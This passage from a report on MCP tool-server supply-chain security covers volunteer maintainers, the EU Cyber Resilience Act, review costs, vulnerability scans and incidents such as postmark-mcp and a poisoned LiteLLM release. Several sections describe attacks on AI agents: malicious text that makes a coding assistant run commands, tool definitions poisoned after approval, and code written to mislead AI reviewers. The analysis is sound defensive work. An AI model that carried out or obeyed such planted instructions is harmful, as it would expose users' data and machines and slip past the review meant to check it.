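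Managed settings can act earlier, by preventing a client from connecting to a server that an administrator has not allowed. aicentral's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* reports that Salesforce offers this in its Agentforce product. This restores something close to the approval that a purchase used to require, but only in the client that has the setting, and Snyk found that 43% of developers run two or more AI coding environments. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, makes the same objection to relying on client makers to refuse deprecated servers, because any client that does not take part can still connect to them.

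For the short term, Cohen prefers a hook, a small program that many clients can run before an agent acts. A hook could look up a package and stop the installation if npm lists it as deprecated. The company would have to set it up in every client, and it might not help when a developer edits the configuration by hand.

Companies that send all npm downloads through an internal repository, as NIST recommends, can also catch a new server there, because the first request for an unknown package can alert a reviewer as an invoice would. This would have caught the old GitHub server, but not the MIOU servers, which came from GitHub rather than npm, or a hosted server, which needs no download.

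Any method that finds servers after they start can find them too late. An hourly scan could have listed a MIOU server long after the malware had run. The delay matters less for an ordinary server, and the security team can still decide whether to keep it. Its inventory entry will have a command and a package name but no contract number.

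## When there is no supplier to question or bind by contract

Suppose the ticketing company from the earlier example never built an MCP server, so a volunteer wrote one and published it on GitHub and npm under the MIT licence, a widely used open-source licence. The volunteer maintains it in the evenings. A developer at the buyer's company installs it. The security team then finds it in a configuration file and starts the same assessment it carried out on the tracker.

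### Assessing a volunteer's server

Without a supplier, the team can still add the server to its inventory and rate its criticality, because it already knows what the tracker holds and what the access token permits. It can also complete most of the 25 questionnaire entries that NIST leaves to the buyer.

The first problem is that the team may have no legal entity to assess. It may know the maintainer only by a username, so it has no company accounts, ownership records or contract number to enter. Nearly every search on a pseudonymous volunteer finds nothing, and an empty result doesn't help the team distinguish a careful retired engineer from a thief who opened the account last week.

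The other 64 entries need answers from the supplier. Questions about staff background checks mean little to a volunteer with no staff, who also has no obvious reason to spend a weekend answering the rest. Companies send such requests anyway. Appelquist (2023) recounts in *When software isn't a "supply"* that a procurement team wrote to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, after a severe flaw was discovered in Log4j, a separate logging library. The team demanded information about curl's use of Log4j by a strict deadline, though the company was not a customer and had no contract with Stenberg.

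There is no audit report because nobody has paid for an audit. Anyone can read the server's source code without asking, which is more access than most software companies give their customers. But the team has no right to audit how the volunteer protects the npm account or who else can publish releases from it, and an attacker who gets into that account can send malicious code to everyone who installs the next version.

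The only legal document is the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the code as long as the licence text stays with it. The software comes "as is", without a warranty, and the authors accept no liability for claims or damages. The organisation therefore has no agreed service level, no deadline for the volunteer to fix a flaw, and nobody to claim against after an honest mistake. Courts in many countries would not let the disclaimer excuse deliberate theft, but the organisation would first have to find the thief.

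The volunteer also has no duty to notify anyone of a breach, and such a duty would be hard to fulfill. The ticketing company had 72 hours to tell its customers. The volunteer has no list of users to notify, because npm gives maintainers download counts but no names. A volunteer who discovered a break-in could only publish a warning on GitHub and hope that users read it.

Ending the relationship is easier than with a company if the server runs locally and did only what it was supposed to do. The team revokes the token and deletes the package, and there is no outside copy of the data to recover. But if the volunteer hosts the server, nobody has promised to delete the data that passed through it.

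### Depierre's argument

*I am not a supplier* (Depierre, 2022) argues that companies have no right to expect any of this from volunteers. Depierre, who maintains open-source libraries, starts from manufacturing, where companies manage a supply chain by building relationships with the firms that sell them parts. Software companies borrowed the idea after faults in other people's libraries broke their products, and wanted the maintainers to follow rules on testing, access and releases. But the maintainers had sold them nothing, and had published the code under a licence that puts all the risk on the user. Depierre compares a company that relies on such code to "a raccoon digging through dumpsters for free code", but would accept the rules in return for a fair price and a different licence.

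The argument shows that the volunteer doesn't owe the user a completed questionnaire, a fix or a warning. But it doesn't follow, as Depierre concludes, that there is no supply chain and that companies should throw their rules away. An organisation can follow NIST's open-source guidance, for example, without the volunteer's help. The ticket server can leak customers' data whether or not anyone had a duty to prevent it. If the user bears all the risk, the user has more reason to check the code.

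Depierre's argument was about libraries and fits a hosted server less well. The licence covers the code, but a volunteer who runs the server for strangers also receives their tokens and data. Data protection law may impose duties on that activity regardless of the code's licence.

Most of the disagreement since then has been about terminology. Appelquist accepts that no supplier agreement exists and suggests "software dependency chain" for conversations with open-source developers, but still finds "supply chain" useful with policymakers. David Wheeler, who directs open-source supply chain security at the Linux Foundation, thinks it is too late to change "supply chain" and blames the confusion on the word "supplier". He would call someone a "vendor" if they receive payment and have a contract, and a "source" if they provide goods or services, paid or not. Under these definitions, a volunteer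 is a source but not a vendor.

Distinguishing a "vendor" from a "source" would improve an assessment form, though it wouldn't make a server safer. A team that enters "source" knows that nobody will answer the questionnaire it would send a vendor, and that it must do the work itself, contribute to the project or pay somebody. The distinction is also useful for official servers, because a company can publish its server under an open licence with the same disclaimer. A customer's contract for the main service may not cover that server, so the customer should check.

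### Paying the maintainer or taking over the work

Wheeler thinks an organisation that wants more than the code should expect to pay for it. It could pay the project, one of its maintainers, or a separate company that supports the software. In an open letter published in *Open infrastructure is not free* (Harris, 2025), the organisations behind PyPI and several other package registries ask heavy commercial users to help fund the infrastructure. They suggest employing maintainers as one way to do it.

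A paid maintainer can sign a contract, answer the questionnaire and promise to report a breach. But the contract is with one person, who may fall ill or lose interest. Few individuals could pay for a large data breach, so a liability clause would be worth little beyond the maintainer's savings and insurance.

Many maintainers may not want the arrangement. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Open Source Security, Depierre cited a survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, in which 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists and only 13% earned most or all of their income from their projects. The unpaid share is probably higher, since Tidelift is more likely to reach people who get paid. Depierre also recalled someone at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, who had millions to spend on open-source security and could not find a way to spend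 it. Depierre attributed this to offers that do not suit hobbyists. One maintainer's funding covered about a quarter of his rent, which is too little to leave a job for.

The organisation can instead maintain the code itself by making a separate copy, called a fork, which the MIT licence allows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* describes a 2026 OpenSSF survey in which organisations kept an average of 86 private forks, at a labour cost of $258,000 per release cycle, or about $3,000 per fork. A small tool server may well cost less, and for something as simple as creating tickets, a team might do better to write its own. OpenSSF expects the expense to push companies towards contributing fixes to the original projects, but 51% of respondents still rely passively on those projects for security fixes.

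### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

Even a paid maintainer is responsible for only part of a tool server's code. The server usually relies on a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for building clients and servers. In April 2026, a dispute over the official MCP SDKs showed how maintainers of each project in a chain can leave a problem to those of the next.

The dispute concerned the command in a client's configuration that starts a local server. The company OX Security was examining GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users enter this command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, any operating-system command entered there would run on the machine hosting the application. If the command did not start an MCP server, the user received an error message, but only after the command had run. OX first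 suspected an adapter from LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's SDK.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a systemic flaw, because every project built on the SDKs inherits it. OX ran commands on six live production platforms, and its reports led to ten CVE entries. The 200,000 figure is an upper estimate of vulnerable running installations, not tool server projects, and is much less certain than the roughly 7,000 that OX found openly reachable on the internet.

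flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes the replies. Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work and "a secure default". LangChain answered that the application's author must check untrusted input. FastMCP, a framework for building tool servers, replied that it was following the MCP specification. Anthropic also told OX that users can approve or refuse the change to their configuration file, as ITPro reports, and later updated its security policy to advise caution and leave safe use to developers. OX objected that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them cannot each discover and fix the same flaw.

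Anthropic's position is reasonable up to a point. The mechanism exists to run commands, and anyone who can freely edit a client's configuration already has considerable control over the machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* applies the same reasoning to malicious local servers and leaves isolating them to whoever runs them. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* calls it fair to hold developers responsible for what they build. It also notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests, which suggests that careful developers can prevent the attack.

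OX is more persuasive about cases in which the person who supplies the command does not own the machine. A remote user of GPT Researcher could run commands on somebody else's computer. In the coding tool Windsurf, an attack required only that the model read malicious text, so Anthropic's point about approval does not hold there. Windsurf was the only coding tool of this kind that OX could attack without any user interaction. Still, a change to the SDKs would protect thousands of projects at once, including those whose authors never read a security notice.

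It is less clear how much OX Security's remedy would achieve. OX proposes, among other things, that the SDKs run only commands on an approved list. Many legitimate servers are launched with `npx`, so the list would have to include it, which would allow almost any package on npm to run. OX itself found that an attacker could use the arguments to `npx` or `npm` to bypass the list of permitted commands in an application called Upsonic. An approved list would stop the crudest attacks, but somebody would still have to decide which packages to trust.

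Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX contacted Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. The official reference servers have a separate Model Context Protocol *Security Policy*, which describes the code as educational examples and rules out vulnerability reports. An organisation that runs the volunteer's ticket server can report a problem to any of these groups, but it has no contract that obliges them to fix the problem.

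### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The law can impose duties where no contract exists. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices that businesses supply on the EU market. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, which include companies that sell software.

Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on the components they build into their products, including open-source components that nobody sells. According to the preamble, suitable checks depend on the risk and include looking for a CE marking (a declaration that a product meets EU requirements), reviewing the component's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases and running extra tests. A manufacturer can do all of these without a reply from the maintainer. A volunteer's server will normally have no CE marking, but the manufacturer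 can still do the other checks.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainer, deal with it in its own product and share any fix it has written. This requires manufacturers to do some work that helps maintainers, whereas the company that wrote to Stenberg wanted a maintainer to work for free.

Unpaid maintainers are largely outside the Act, which covers open-source software only when somebody supplies it commercially. Neither regular releases nor donations accepted without the aim of making a profit make a project commercial. Under guidance the European Commission published on July 27, 2026, donations can count as commercial if users effectively have to donate to get the software or its updates, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out*. The guidance is not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice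 can interpret the law authoritatively, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out.

These rules complicate Depierre's offer to become a supplier for a fair price. A developer who intends to make money from open-source software is likely to be a manufacturer with the full set of duties, according to GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024). Financial support from a company does not by itself make a developer a manufacturer. A grant is therefore probably safer for the volunteer than a profitable support contract, although the organisation would get fewer promises in return.

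Article 24 places lighter duties on open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities, according to the text in Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*. Only a legal person, such as a foundation or company, can be a steward, so a volunteer acting alone cannot. The foundation that now hosts MCP might qualify as a steward of the official SDKs, but it would not be responsible for the thousands of servers that other people build with them.

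Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes to assess the security of open-source software. Developers, users and other third parties could take part (Springlex, *Security attestation of free and open-source software*), and the Act's preamble allows users to pay for an assessment. One organisation could then fund an assessment of the ticket server, and others could reuse the result. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, presents this as a possible source of long-term funding for projects. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, warns that programmes in which projects attest to their own security could upset the balance that Article 25 was meant to achieve. If manufacturers came to expect such a statement from every project, volunteers would again have to fill in forms. The minutes of the European Commission's *5th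 Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) show that in June the Commission was still waiting for the final report of a study on the subject.

In December 2026, the main duty in force is reporting. Since September 11, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) tells maintainers that a manufacturer may contact them for help with a vulnerability, but that the manufacturer is responsible for reporting it. The due diligence and steward requirements apply from December 11, 2027. In the OpenSSF survey, 61% of non-commercial developers were unsure of their status under the Act.

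An organisation that installs the ticket server only for its own staff does not supply it to the market. It is therefore not the server's manufacturer, and Article 13 does not require it to check the code, now or in 2027. It would have to check the code if it sold a product that included the server. The Act also gives the organisation little protection as a user, because nobody has to keep a volunteer's server updated. Even a company's hosted server may fall outside the Act, because under the July guidance software that runs remotely is not a product merely because users can access it. The organisation may benefit indirectly if a manufacturer builds the volunteer's server into a product and sends back a fix, but manufacturers will never use most little-used servers in this way.

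The organisation may still have to check the server because of other obligations. These could come from its ISO 27001 certification, safeguards it has promised its customers, or the EU's separate cybersecurity directive for essential and important entities (Directive 2022/2555). In each case, its own staff or someone it pays must do the checking.

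## The cost of reviewing servers one by one

Whether an organisation can afford to check every tool server itself depends on how many it runs, how long a first review takes, how often the servers change, and how long it takes to check a change:

*yearly hours = servers × (first review + later versions × re-review)*

"Later versions" is the average number of new versions a server publishes in the year, not counting the first. Suppose a first review takes four hours and reviewing each later version takes one. Four hours is not a high estimate. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 583 server projects with at least ten stars and found a median of 925 lines of code. To read that much in four hours, a reviewer would have to cover about 230 lines an hour, with no time left to read the tool definitions, check what the access token permits or write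 up the result.

Some servers are far larger. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PromptX, which has about 3,700 stars, contains 84,700 lines. At the same pace, one person would need about nine weeks to read it.

### The whole Registry, and one organisation

Kraishan's snapshot of the MCP Registry contains 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Apart from each server's first version, that leaves 50,963 later versions, or about 2.35 per server. Reviewing every server once would take about 87,000 hours, and reviewing the later versions would take another 51,000. The total is roughly a year of full-time work for 80 people.

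For an organisation with 40 average servers, the first reviews take 160 hours and reviews of later versions take about 94. Together, that is a little over six weeks of work for one person. A bank could easily spare that time, but a company with a single security engineer would struggle to.

The re-review figure is the less certain of the two. The version records cover September 2025 to August 2026, but many servers joined partway through, so a full year of records for every server would include more versions. But Kraishan's analysis of changes covers only 37,160 steps from one version to the next, and using that count would reduce the organisation's 94 hours to 69.

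The number of versions per server also varies widely around the average. About 59% of servers published only one version, while one server published 1,159. Re-reviewing that server after each release would take over four times as long as all the other work in the example. An organisation could avoid most of these reviews by staying on an old version, but it might then miss security fixes.

An organisation can count its own servers and doesn't need to review the whole Registry. But the four hours cover only the server's own code. If each server had 50 dependencies and each took an hour to review, 40 servers would need another 2,000 hours. The real number would be lower because servers share libraries. Guo and colleagues found that more than 93% of servers were written in JavaScript or Python, and that many relied on the same few libraries to check their input. A team could review such a library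 once for all its servers, although a flaw in it would affect many of them at once.

Other organisations that run the same servers have to repeat the work unless someone shares the results. If about 540 organisations each reviewed 40 servers, they would spend as many hours in total as it would take to review the entire Registry once, and they might all have reviewed the same 40 servers.

### What a scan of 14,353 servers found

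An organisation could save much of this time if it knew in advance which servers needed a close look. Kraishan's census, published in September 2026, tests whether the information on a project's page helps identify them, and estimates how many servers have a serious weakness.

Kraishan downloaded code from GitHub for 14,353 servers, taking at most 40 files from each project. Most of the remaining third of the Registry had no GitHub address or a broken one. A scanner then searched the files for 31 text patterns, grouped into eight classes of weakness. One class covers servers that take a token from the caller and pass it on to another service.

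Patterns like these also match harmless code, so Kraishan checked a sample of 414 items by hand. The sample included 42 findings from each of the seven classes that produced any, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. In the sample, 165 of the 294 findings were real, a precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.17 to 0.93 between classes. To correct for false alarms, Kraishan multiplied the share of servers flagged in each class by that class's precision.

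| Weakness | Severity | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | High | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | Low | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing requests | Medium | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | High | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | Medium | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
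| Careless handling of secrets | Medium | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Passing on the caller's token | High | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | High | 0% | Not measured | Not measured |

The scanner did well on problems that can be identified from a short piece of text, such as a dependency with no version number. It did badly on command injection, where a reviewer has to follow a value through the program to see whether it reaches a system command unchecked. Of the 42 injection findings in the sample, 35 were false alarms.

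The scanner flagged 11.1% of servers for at least one high-severity weakness, and the corrected figure is about 7.6%. Nearly all of this comes from servers that accept network connections without checking who is connecting. On an office laptop, such a server might let anyone on the same network use its tools and the token the developer gave it.

The correction removes false alarms but does not account for weaknesses the scanner missed. Kraishan found a real problem in two of the 120 unflagged files and treats this miss rate as small. But the scan covered 248,817 files, and if the same share, 1.7%, of all unflagged files had a problem, that would be roughly 4,000 files, almost as many as the scanner's 4,719 findings. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true rate could be well above 7.6%.

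The scan found no overt tool poisoning, so Kraishan puts the upper limit on its prevalence at 0.027% of all scanned servers. The limit is about 0.09% when counting only the 4,238 projects whose tool definitions the scanner could read.

Even a fairly low rate of weaknesses adds up when an organisation chooses several servers. If each server has a 7.6% chance of a high-severity weakness, the chance that at least one of ten independently chosen servers has one is about 55% (1 − 0.924¹⁰).

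Real choices of servers are unlikely to be independent. Developers often copy unsafe defaults from the same templates and frameworks. The scanner also flagged 8.0% of npm servers for a high-severity weakness, but about 16% of those on PyPI. A team that installs ten servers of the same kind may therefore get the same weakness several times or not at all. If all ten were copies of one template, the chance of at least one weak server would fall to 7.6%, but if one were weak, all ten would be. The expected number of weak servers is 0.76 whether the servers are independent or identical.

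### Whether stars and other signals help

Kraishan tested whether six facts about a project could predict a high-severity finding: its stars, number of files, age, recent activity, licence, and whether its owner had archived it. The model had a pseudo-R² of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means the facts are no help and 1 means perfect prediction. Having a licence made no difference, and neither did an update in the past 180 days.

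Star counts were only a weak guide to which servers the scanner flagged. It flagged 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% overall. The rate was highest in the second-least popular tenth, at 18.6%, and rose and fell without a clear pattern in between. If a team waived reviews for the most popular tenth, it would save 10% of the work and skip about 7% of the flagged servers, only slightly less than the 10% it would expect to skip by choosing servers at random.

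Stars look more reassuring when the model compares projects of the same size and age. In that comparison, the odds of a finding for a server with 1,000 stars are about a fifth of those for a server with none. But popular projects tend to have more files, and projects with more files had more findings. Part of the effect of file count may come from the scanner, which has more chances to find a match in a large project.

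Kraishan used the scanner's uncorrected findings in this test, so the model's targets included false alarms. Stars might therefore predict real weaknesses somewhat better than the low score suggests, but attackers can fake them, as the MIOU attackers did.

Two narrower signals did better. Among the 308 servers that offered SSE, an outdated way to connect, the scanner flagged 44.2% for a high-severity weakness. Servers that had changed their description or address while keeping the same identifiers had about three times the odds of such a finding. These signals could help a team decide which servers to review first, but many weak servers show neither.

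Signs of AI-written code are another possible signal. *Hunt Them All*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, found such signs in 42.6% of projects with a confirmed vulnerability. They estimate that at least 20% of all server projects contain AI-written code. The signs include emoji in the code and many error-handling blocks in one file. Both are more likely in a large project, so the difference may again partly reflect size.

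### Why other scans give different rates

Li and Gao (2025) also scanned servers from several marketplaces for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. At first, their results seem to contradict those of the other large studies.

| Study | Servers examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 from the MCP Registry | High-severity patterns, mostly missing authentication | 11.1%, or about 7.6% corrected |
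| Hasan and colleagues | 583 projects with at least ten stars | Vulnerabilities reported by a general code checker | 7.2% |
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 listings on four marketplaces | Dangerous code connected to a tool | 1.2% to 4.4%, depending on the marketplace |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 projects | Exploitable flaws, leaving out missing authentication | About 4%, by their estimate |
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 from six marketplaces | Any call to a sensitive function | About 51% |
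| *Exposed by Design* | 414 running on the internet | No OAuth, a standard login method | 91.8% |

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a problem. Guo and colleagues counted servers that can make network requests, run commands or change files. A ticket server has to make network requests to do its job, so their figure shows how much servers can do and says little about how many are unsafe. (The introduction to their paper gives 11.2% for what seems to be the same measure, which does not match the 4,095 servers in their results.)

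Authentication makes almost as large a difference. Oliveira and Fiser deliberately left it out because most tool servers have none. Leaving it out would lower Kraishan's corrected high-severity rate from 7.6% to about 0.7%. The 91.8% in *Exposed by Design* includes servers that may not need a login, such as one that offers public weather data. The same study sent test requests to the running servers and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including ways to read a database or reach a cloud provider's internal services. Such tests can find configuration mistakes that may not appear in a server's source code.

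In Hasan and colleagues' study, half of the affected servers had exposed credentials, such as the developer's own OpenAI key. A leaked key like this mainly costs the developer money. A leaked GitHub token is more dangerous to users because a thief may be able to change the server's code. Li and Gao found nine such tokens in 5,659 configuration examples on the marketplace mcp.so, and five still worked.

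Hasan and colleagues also report possible tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, which seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding of zero. That is four of 73 servers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. They also used a different scanner, which ran each server and read the tool descriptions it returned. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them deliberate demonstrations of the attack.

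The studies also differ in how they checked their findings. Li and Gao manually checked 41 servers their program had flagged and confirmed 37, a precision of 90%. Their program looked for dangerous code connected to a tool, which probably explains why it did so much better than Kraishan's patterns for injection. Without a manual check, a high rate may only mean that the scanner raises many false alarms.

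Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent flag possible vulnerabilities and eventually confirmed 93 out of a sample of 2,287, or 4.1%. They applied this rate to the 19,000 projects to estimate that about 770 are vulnerable, but the rate is for flagged findings, not projects. The agent flagged just over 15,000 findings, and 4.1% of those is about 610 vulnerabilities. Some projects have more than one, so at most 3.2% of projects would be vulnerable. The true number could be higher if a later filtering step discarded real vulnerabilities, but they did not measure whether it did.

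Together, the studies suggest that a few per cent of servers have an exploitable flaw in their code and many more lack authentication. None measures how many servers are malicious.

### Whether AI reviewers change the cost

Oliveira and Fiser used AI because they could not read 19,000 projects themselves, but they still had to check hundreds of its reports by hand. Their first agent, which used Google's Gemini, reported 17,558 vulnerabilities and flagged almost anything that looked suspicious, despite instructions not to. A second pass with the same model removed only about 2,500. They then gave the sample of 2,287 to an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, which kept 438. The researchers checked all of these and confirmed 93, so they read nearly five reports for each real vulnerability.

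Many of the false alarms arose because the agent ignored the server's purpose. For example, it reported that an attacker could change a database through a flaw in one tool, even though the server already allowed such changes elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues reduced false alarms by requiring a working attack. Their system, VIPER-MCP, first checks whether text from a tool call can reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs a system command. A model then writes a request to exploit the flaw, and an AI agent connected to the server tries to carry it out. If the attack fails, the system rewrites the request based on what happened. In one case, the agent kept correcting a malicious file path into a harmless one, and the attack succeeded only after eight rounds. The system reports a vulnerability only if the attack has a visible effect.

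The researchers tested it on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had found free of such flaws. It missed ten of the vulnerable servers, or 7.7%, and raised no false alarms. A scanner from Cisco that used the same model, GPT-5.4, missed 95 and raised 32 false alarms. The Cisco scanner checked the servers' descriptions and settings, but most of the flaws were in the code. The way a reviewer uses a model therefore matters at least as much as the choice of model.

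When few servers are vulnerable, false alarms can far outnumber real findings. Suppose 40 servers out of 1,000 have a flaw of this kind. At the rates in the test, the Cisco scanner would find 11 of them and wrongly flag about 236 others, all of which somebody would have to check. VIPER-MCP would find 37 and wrongly flag few others, if any.

The test probably overstates how well VIPER-MCP detects flaws, because the system had already discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. If all ten misses were among the other 63, as seems likely, it missed about 16% of the flaws that others had found.

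A full run takes about 15 minutes of computing time per server, so the system could test an organisation's 40 servers unattended in about ten hours. Sun and colleagues ran it on 39,884 projects and found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. That is far fewer than the other studies would suggest, partly because the system checks for only three kinds of flaw and needs a working attack for each. It does not check for missing authentication, deliberate malware like MIOU, or SQL injection (an attack on database queries), which was the most common vulnerability Oliveira and Fiser confirmed. A clean result therefore rules out much less than a four-hour review by a competent person.

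General-purpose AI reviewers have a wider scope. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that takes about 20 minutes to review a typical change. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but this does not measure how many bugs it missed. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* gives a typical price of $15 to $25 per review. At that price, reviewing the 94 later versions in the example would cost about $1,400 to $2,400 a year. AI reviewers can also handle large volumes of code. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the company's own security reviewer scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found critical problems in fewer than 0.1% of them.

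These products mostly check code that a company's own developers wrote in good faith. The author of a malicious server can run the same reviewer before publishing and adjust the code until it passes. The author can also add text to the code to mislead the reviewing model. No study here measures how well AI reviewers withstand these tactics. AI models have improved since these tests, though, so current reviewers probably find more of the ordinary flaws.

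AI can therefore do most of the reading, but someone in the organisation still has to judge the findings and decide whether to grant the server the requested access. If that takes half an hour for a new server and ten minutes for a later version, the organisation with 40 servers would need about 36 hours of staff time a year instead of 254. Later versions would account for almost half of those 36 hours.

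## Why an approval goes out of date

A server can change without its maintainer publishing a new version, and the estimate of 36 hours a year does not account for this. A reviewer who approves the volunteer's ticket server is approving its code, the packages it depends on, its tool definitions and, if somebody hosts it, the software running at its web address. Any of these can change the next day, often without a new version number.

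| What changes | What the client shows | How a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The server's own code | Nothing, if the tools look the same | A new version number on npm or PyPI; no sign for a hosted server |
| Its dependencies | Nothing | By comparing lists of installed packages |
| Its tool definitions | Usually nothing, though the model reads the new text | By comparing a saved copy with what `tools/list` returns |
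| The web address behind its name | Usually nothing | By comparing a saved address with the current Registry entry |

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email on behalf of companies and has published an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025, somebody copied the server's code and uploaded it to npm as `postmark-mcp`. Koi, a security company, reports that the first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email an assistant sent through the server, including any invoices or password resets, to an address the developer controlled.

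The assistant could not detect the extra recipient because the server added it after the model had written its call, then reported as usual that the email had gone out. A customer could still find the address in its email logs.

Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but in this case the clean period lasted about two days. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17. Postmark states that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm. Reading the first version's code would not have revealed a problem, but a reviewer who asked Postmark who owned the package could have rejected it from the start.

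Nobody knows how many emails the developer collected. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, but the package had only 1,643 downloads in total. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer didn't reply and deleted the package from npm. Copies already on users' machines could still forward email. Koi reported the package on September 25, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). A public record of the malware, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed a day later.

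Pinning would have kept anyone who had installed an earlier version, such as 1.0.15, from running the added line. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* shows that pinning only requires changing `some-mcp-server` to `some-mcp-server@1.2.3` in the configuration. `npx` then keeps running version 1.2.3 until somebody edits the number.

Official servers can change in the same way. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists as malicious three consecutive versions of the MCP server from Postman, which makes tools for working with web APIs. The versions date from November 2025, when a worm was spreading through npm packages. Postman's customers had a company to complain to, but a client without a pinned version could still have downloaded the malware.

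### Corelight's test of a pinned server

Pinning a server's version does not necessarily pin the packages it depends on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes what James Lagermann found in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. AI coding assistants on an administrator's workstation started their servers with `uvx`, and each configuration entry named an exact release or commit. Over five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, even though its configuration did not change. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for login tokens and the MCP SDK.

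A Python package usually declares its dependencies loosely, such as "version 2 or later". Many projects therefore also keep a lock file, which records one exact version of every package. A good lock file also records a hash of each package's contents, as Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool* explains, so an installer can detect a changed file even if its version number is the same. One community server in Corelight's lab had a lock file like this, but `uvx` ignored it and used the loose declarations. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever matching versions were on PyPI that day.

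The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a cached copy, but the assistant rebuilt the environment often enough that the cache held 19 separate builds of the same release.

JavaScript servers have a similar problem. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, npm 12 no longer reads the type of lock file that package authors could ship inside an npm package. OpenClaw therefore packs most plugins' dependencies into the plugin itself, so every user receives the same files.

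Lagermann's team also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at every installation or container build. Fetching at launch is riskier because the server can change each time it starts, while a container image stays the same until somebody rebuilds it. Lagermann adds that every administrator he has asked was running at least one server with this fault. This would be expected if the 35 servers are typical, since an administrator with five servers chosen at random would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding it.

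Nearly all such changes are ordinary updates, but a launcher can fetch a malicious release in the short time before anyone removes it. On March 24, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, as FutureSearch (2026) reported that day. FutureSearch, an AI company, had an old MCP server that used LiteLLM without fixing its version. When the code editor Cursor started this server on an employee's laptop, `uvx` downloaded the malicious release minutes after the attackers had uploaded it, according to FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*. The malware was meant to steal credentials, and the employee might not have noticed it if a mistake had not made it launch copies of itself until the laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running.

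PyPI quarantined the bad versions of LiteLLM within 46 minutes, but they had already been downloaded 47,000 times, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. Of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% had version requirements that would have allowed the bad versions. FutureSearch had written the server and had not changed it that day, so even a perfect assessment of the maintainer would have missed the problem. Reading the server's list of dependencies would at least have shown that it did not pin LiteLLM to a specific version.

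### Tool definitions and behaviour

A client asks for the tool definitions when it connects, so a server can pass a review with harmless descriptions and return poisoned ones the next day. *MCP-38* lists this attack and notes that clients did not alert users to changed definitions as of March 2026. The protocol lets a server send a message announcing a new tool list, but a malicious server can choose not to send it. Even an honest announcement may have no effect, as users on Cursor's forum have complained.

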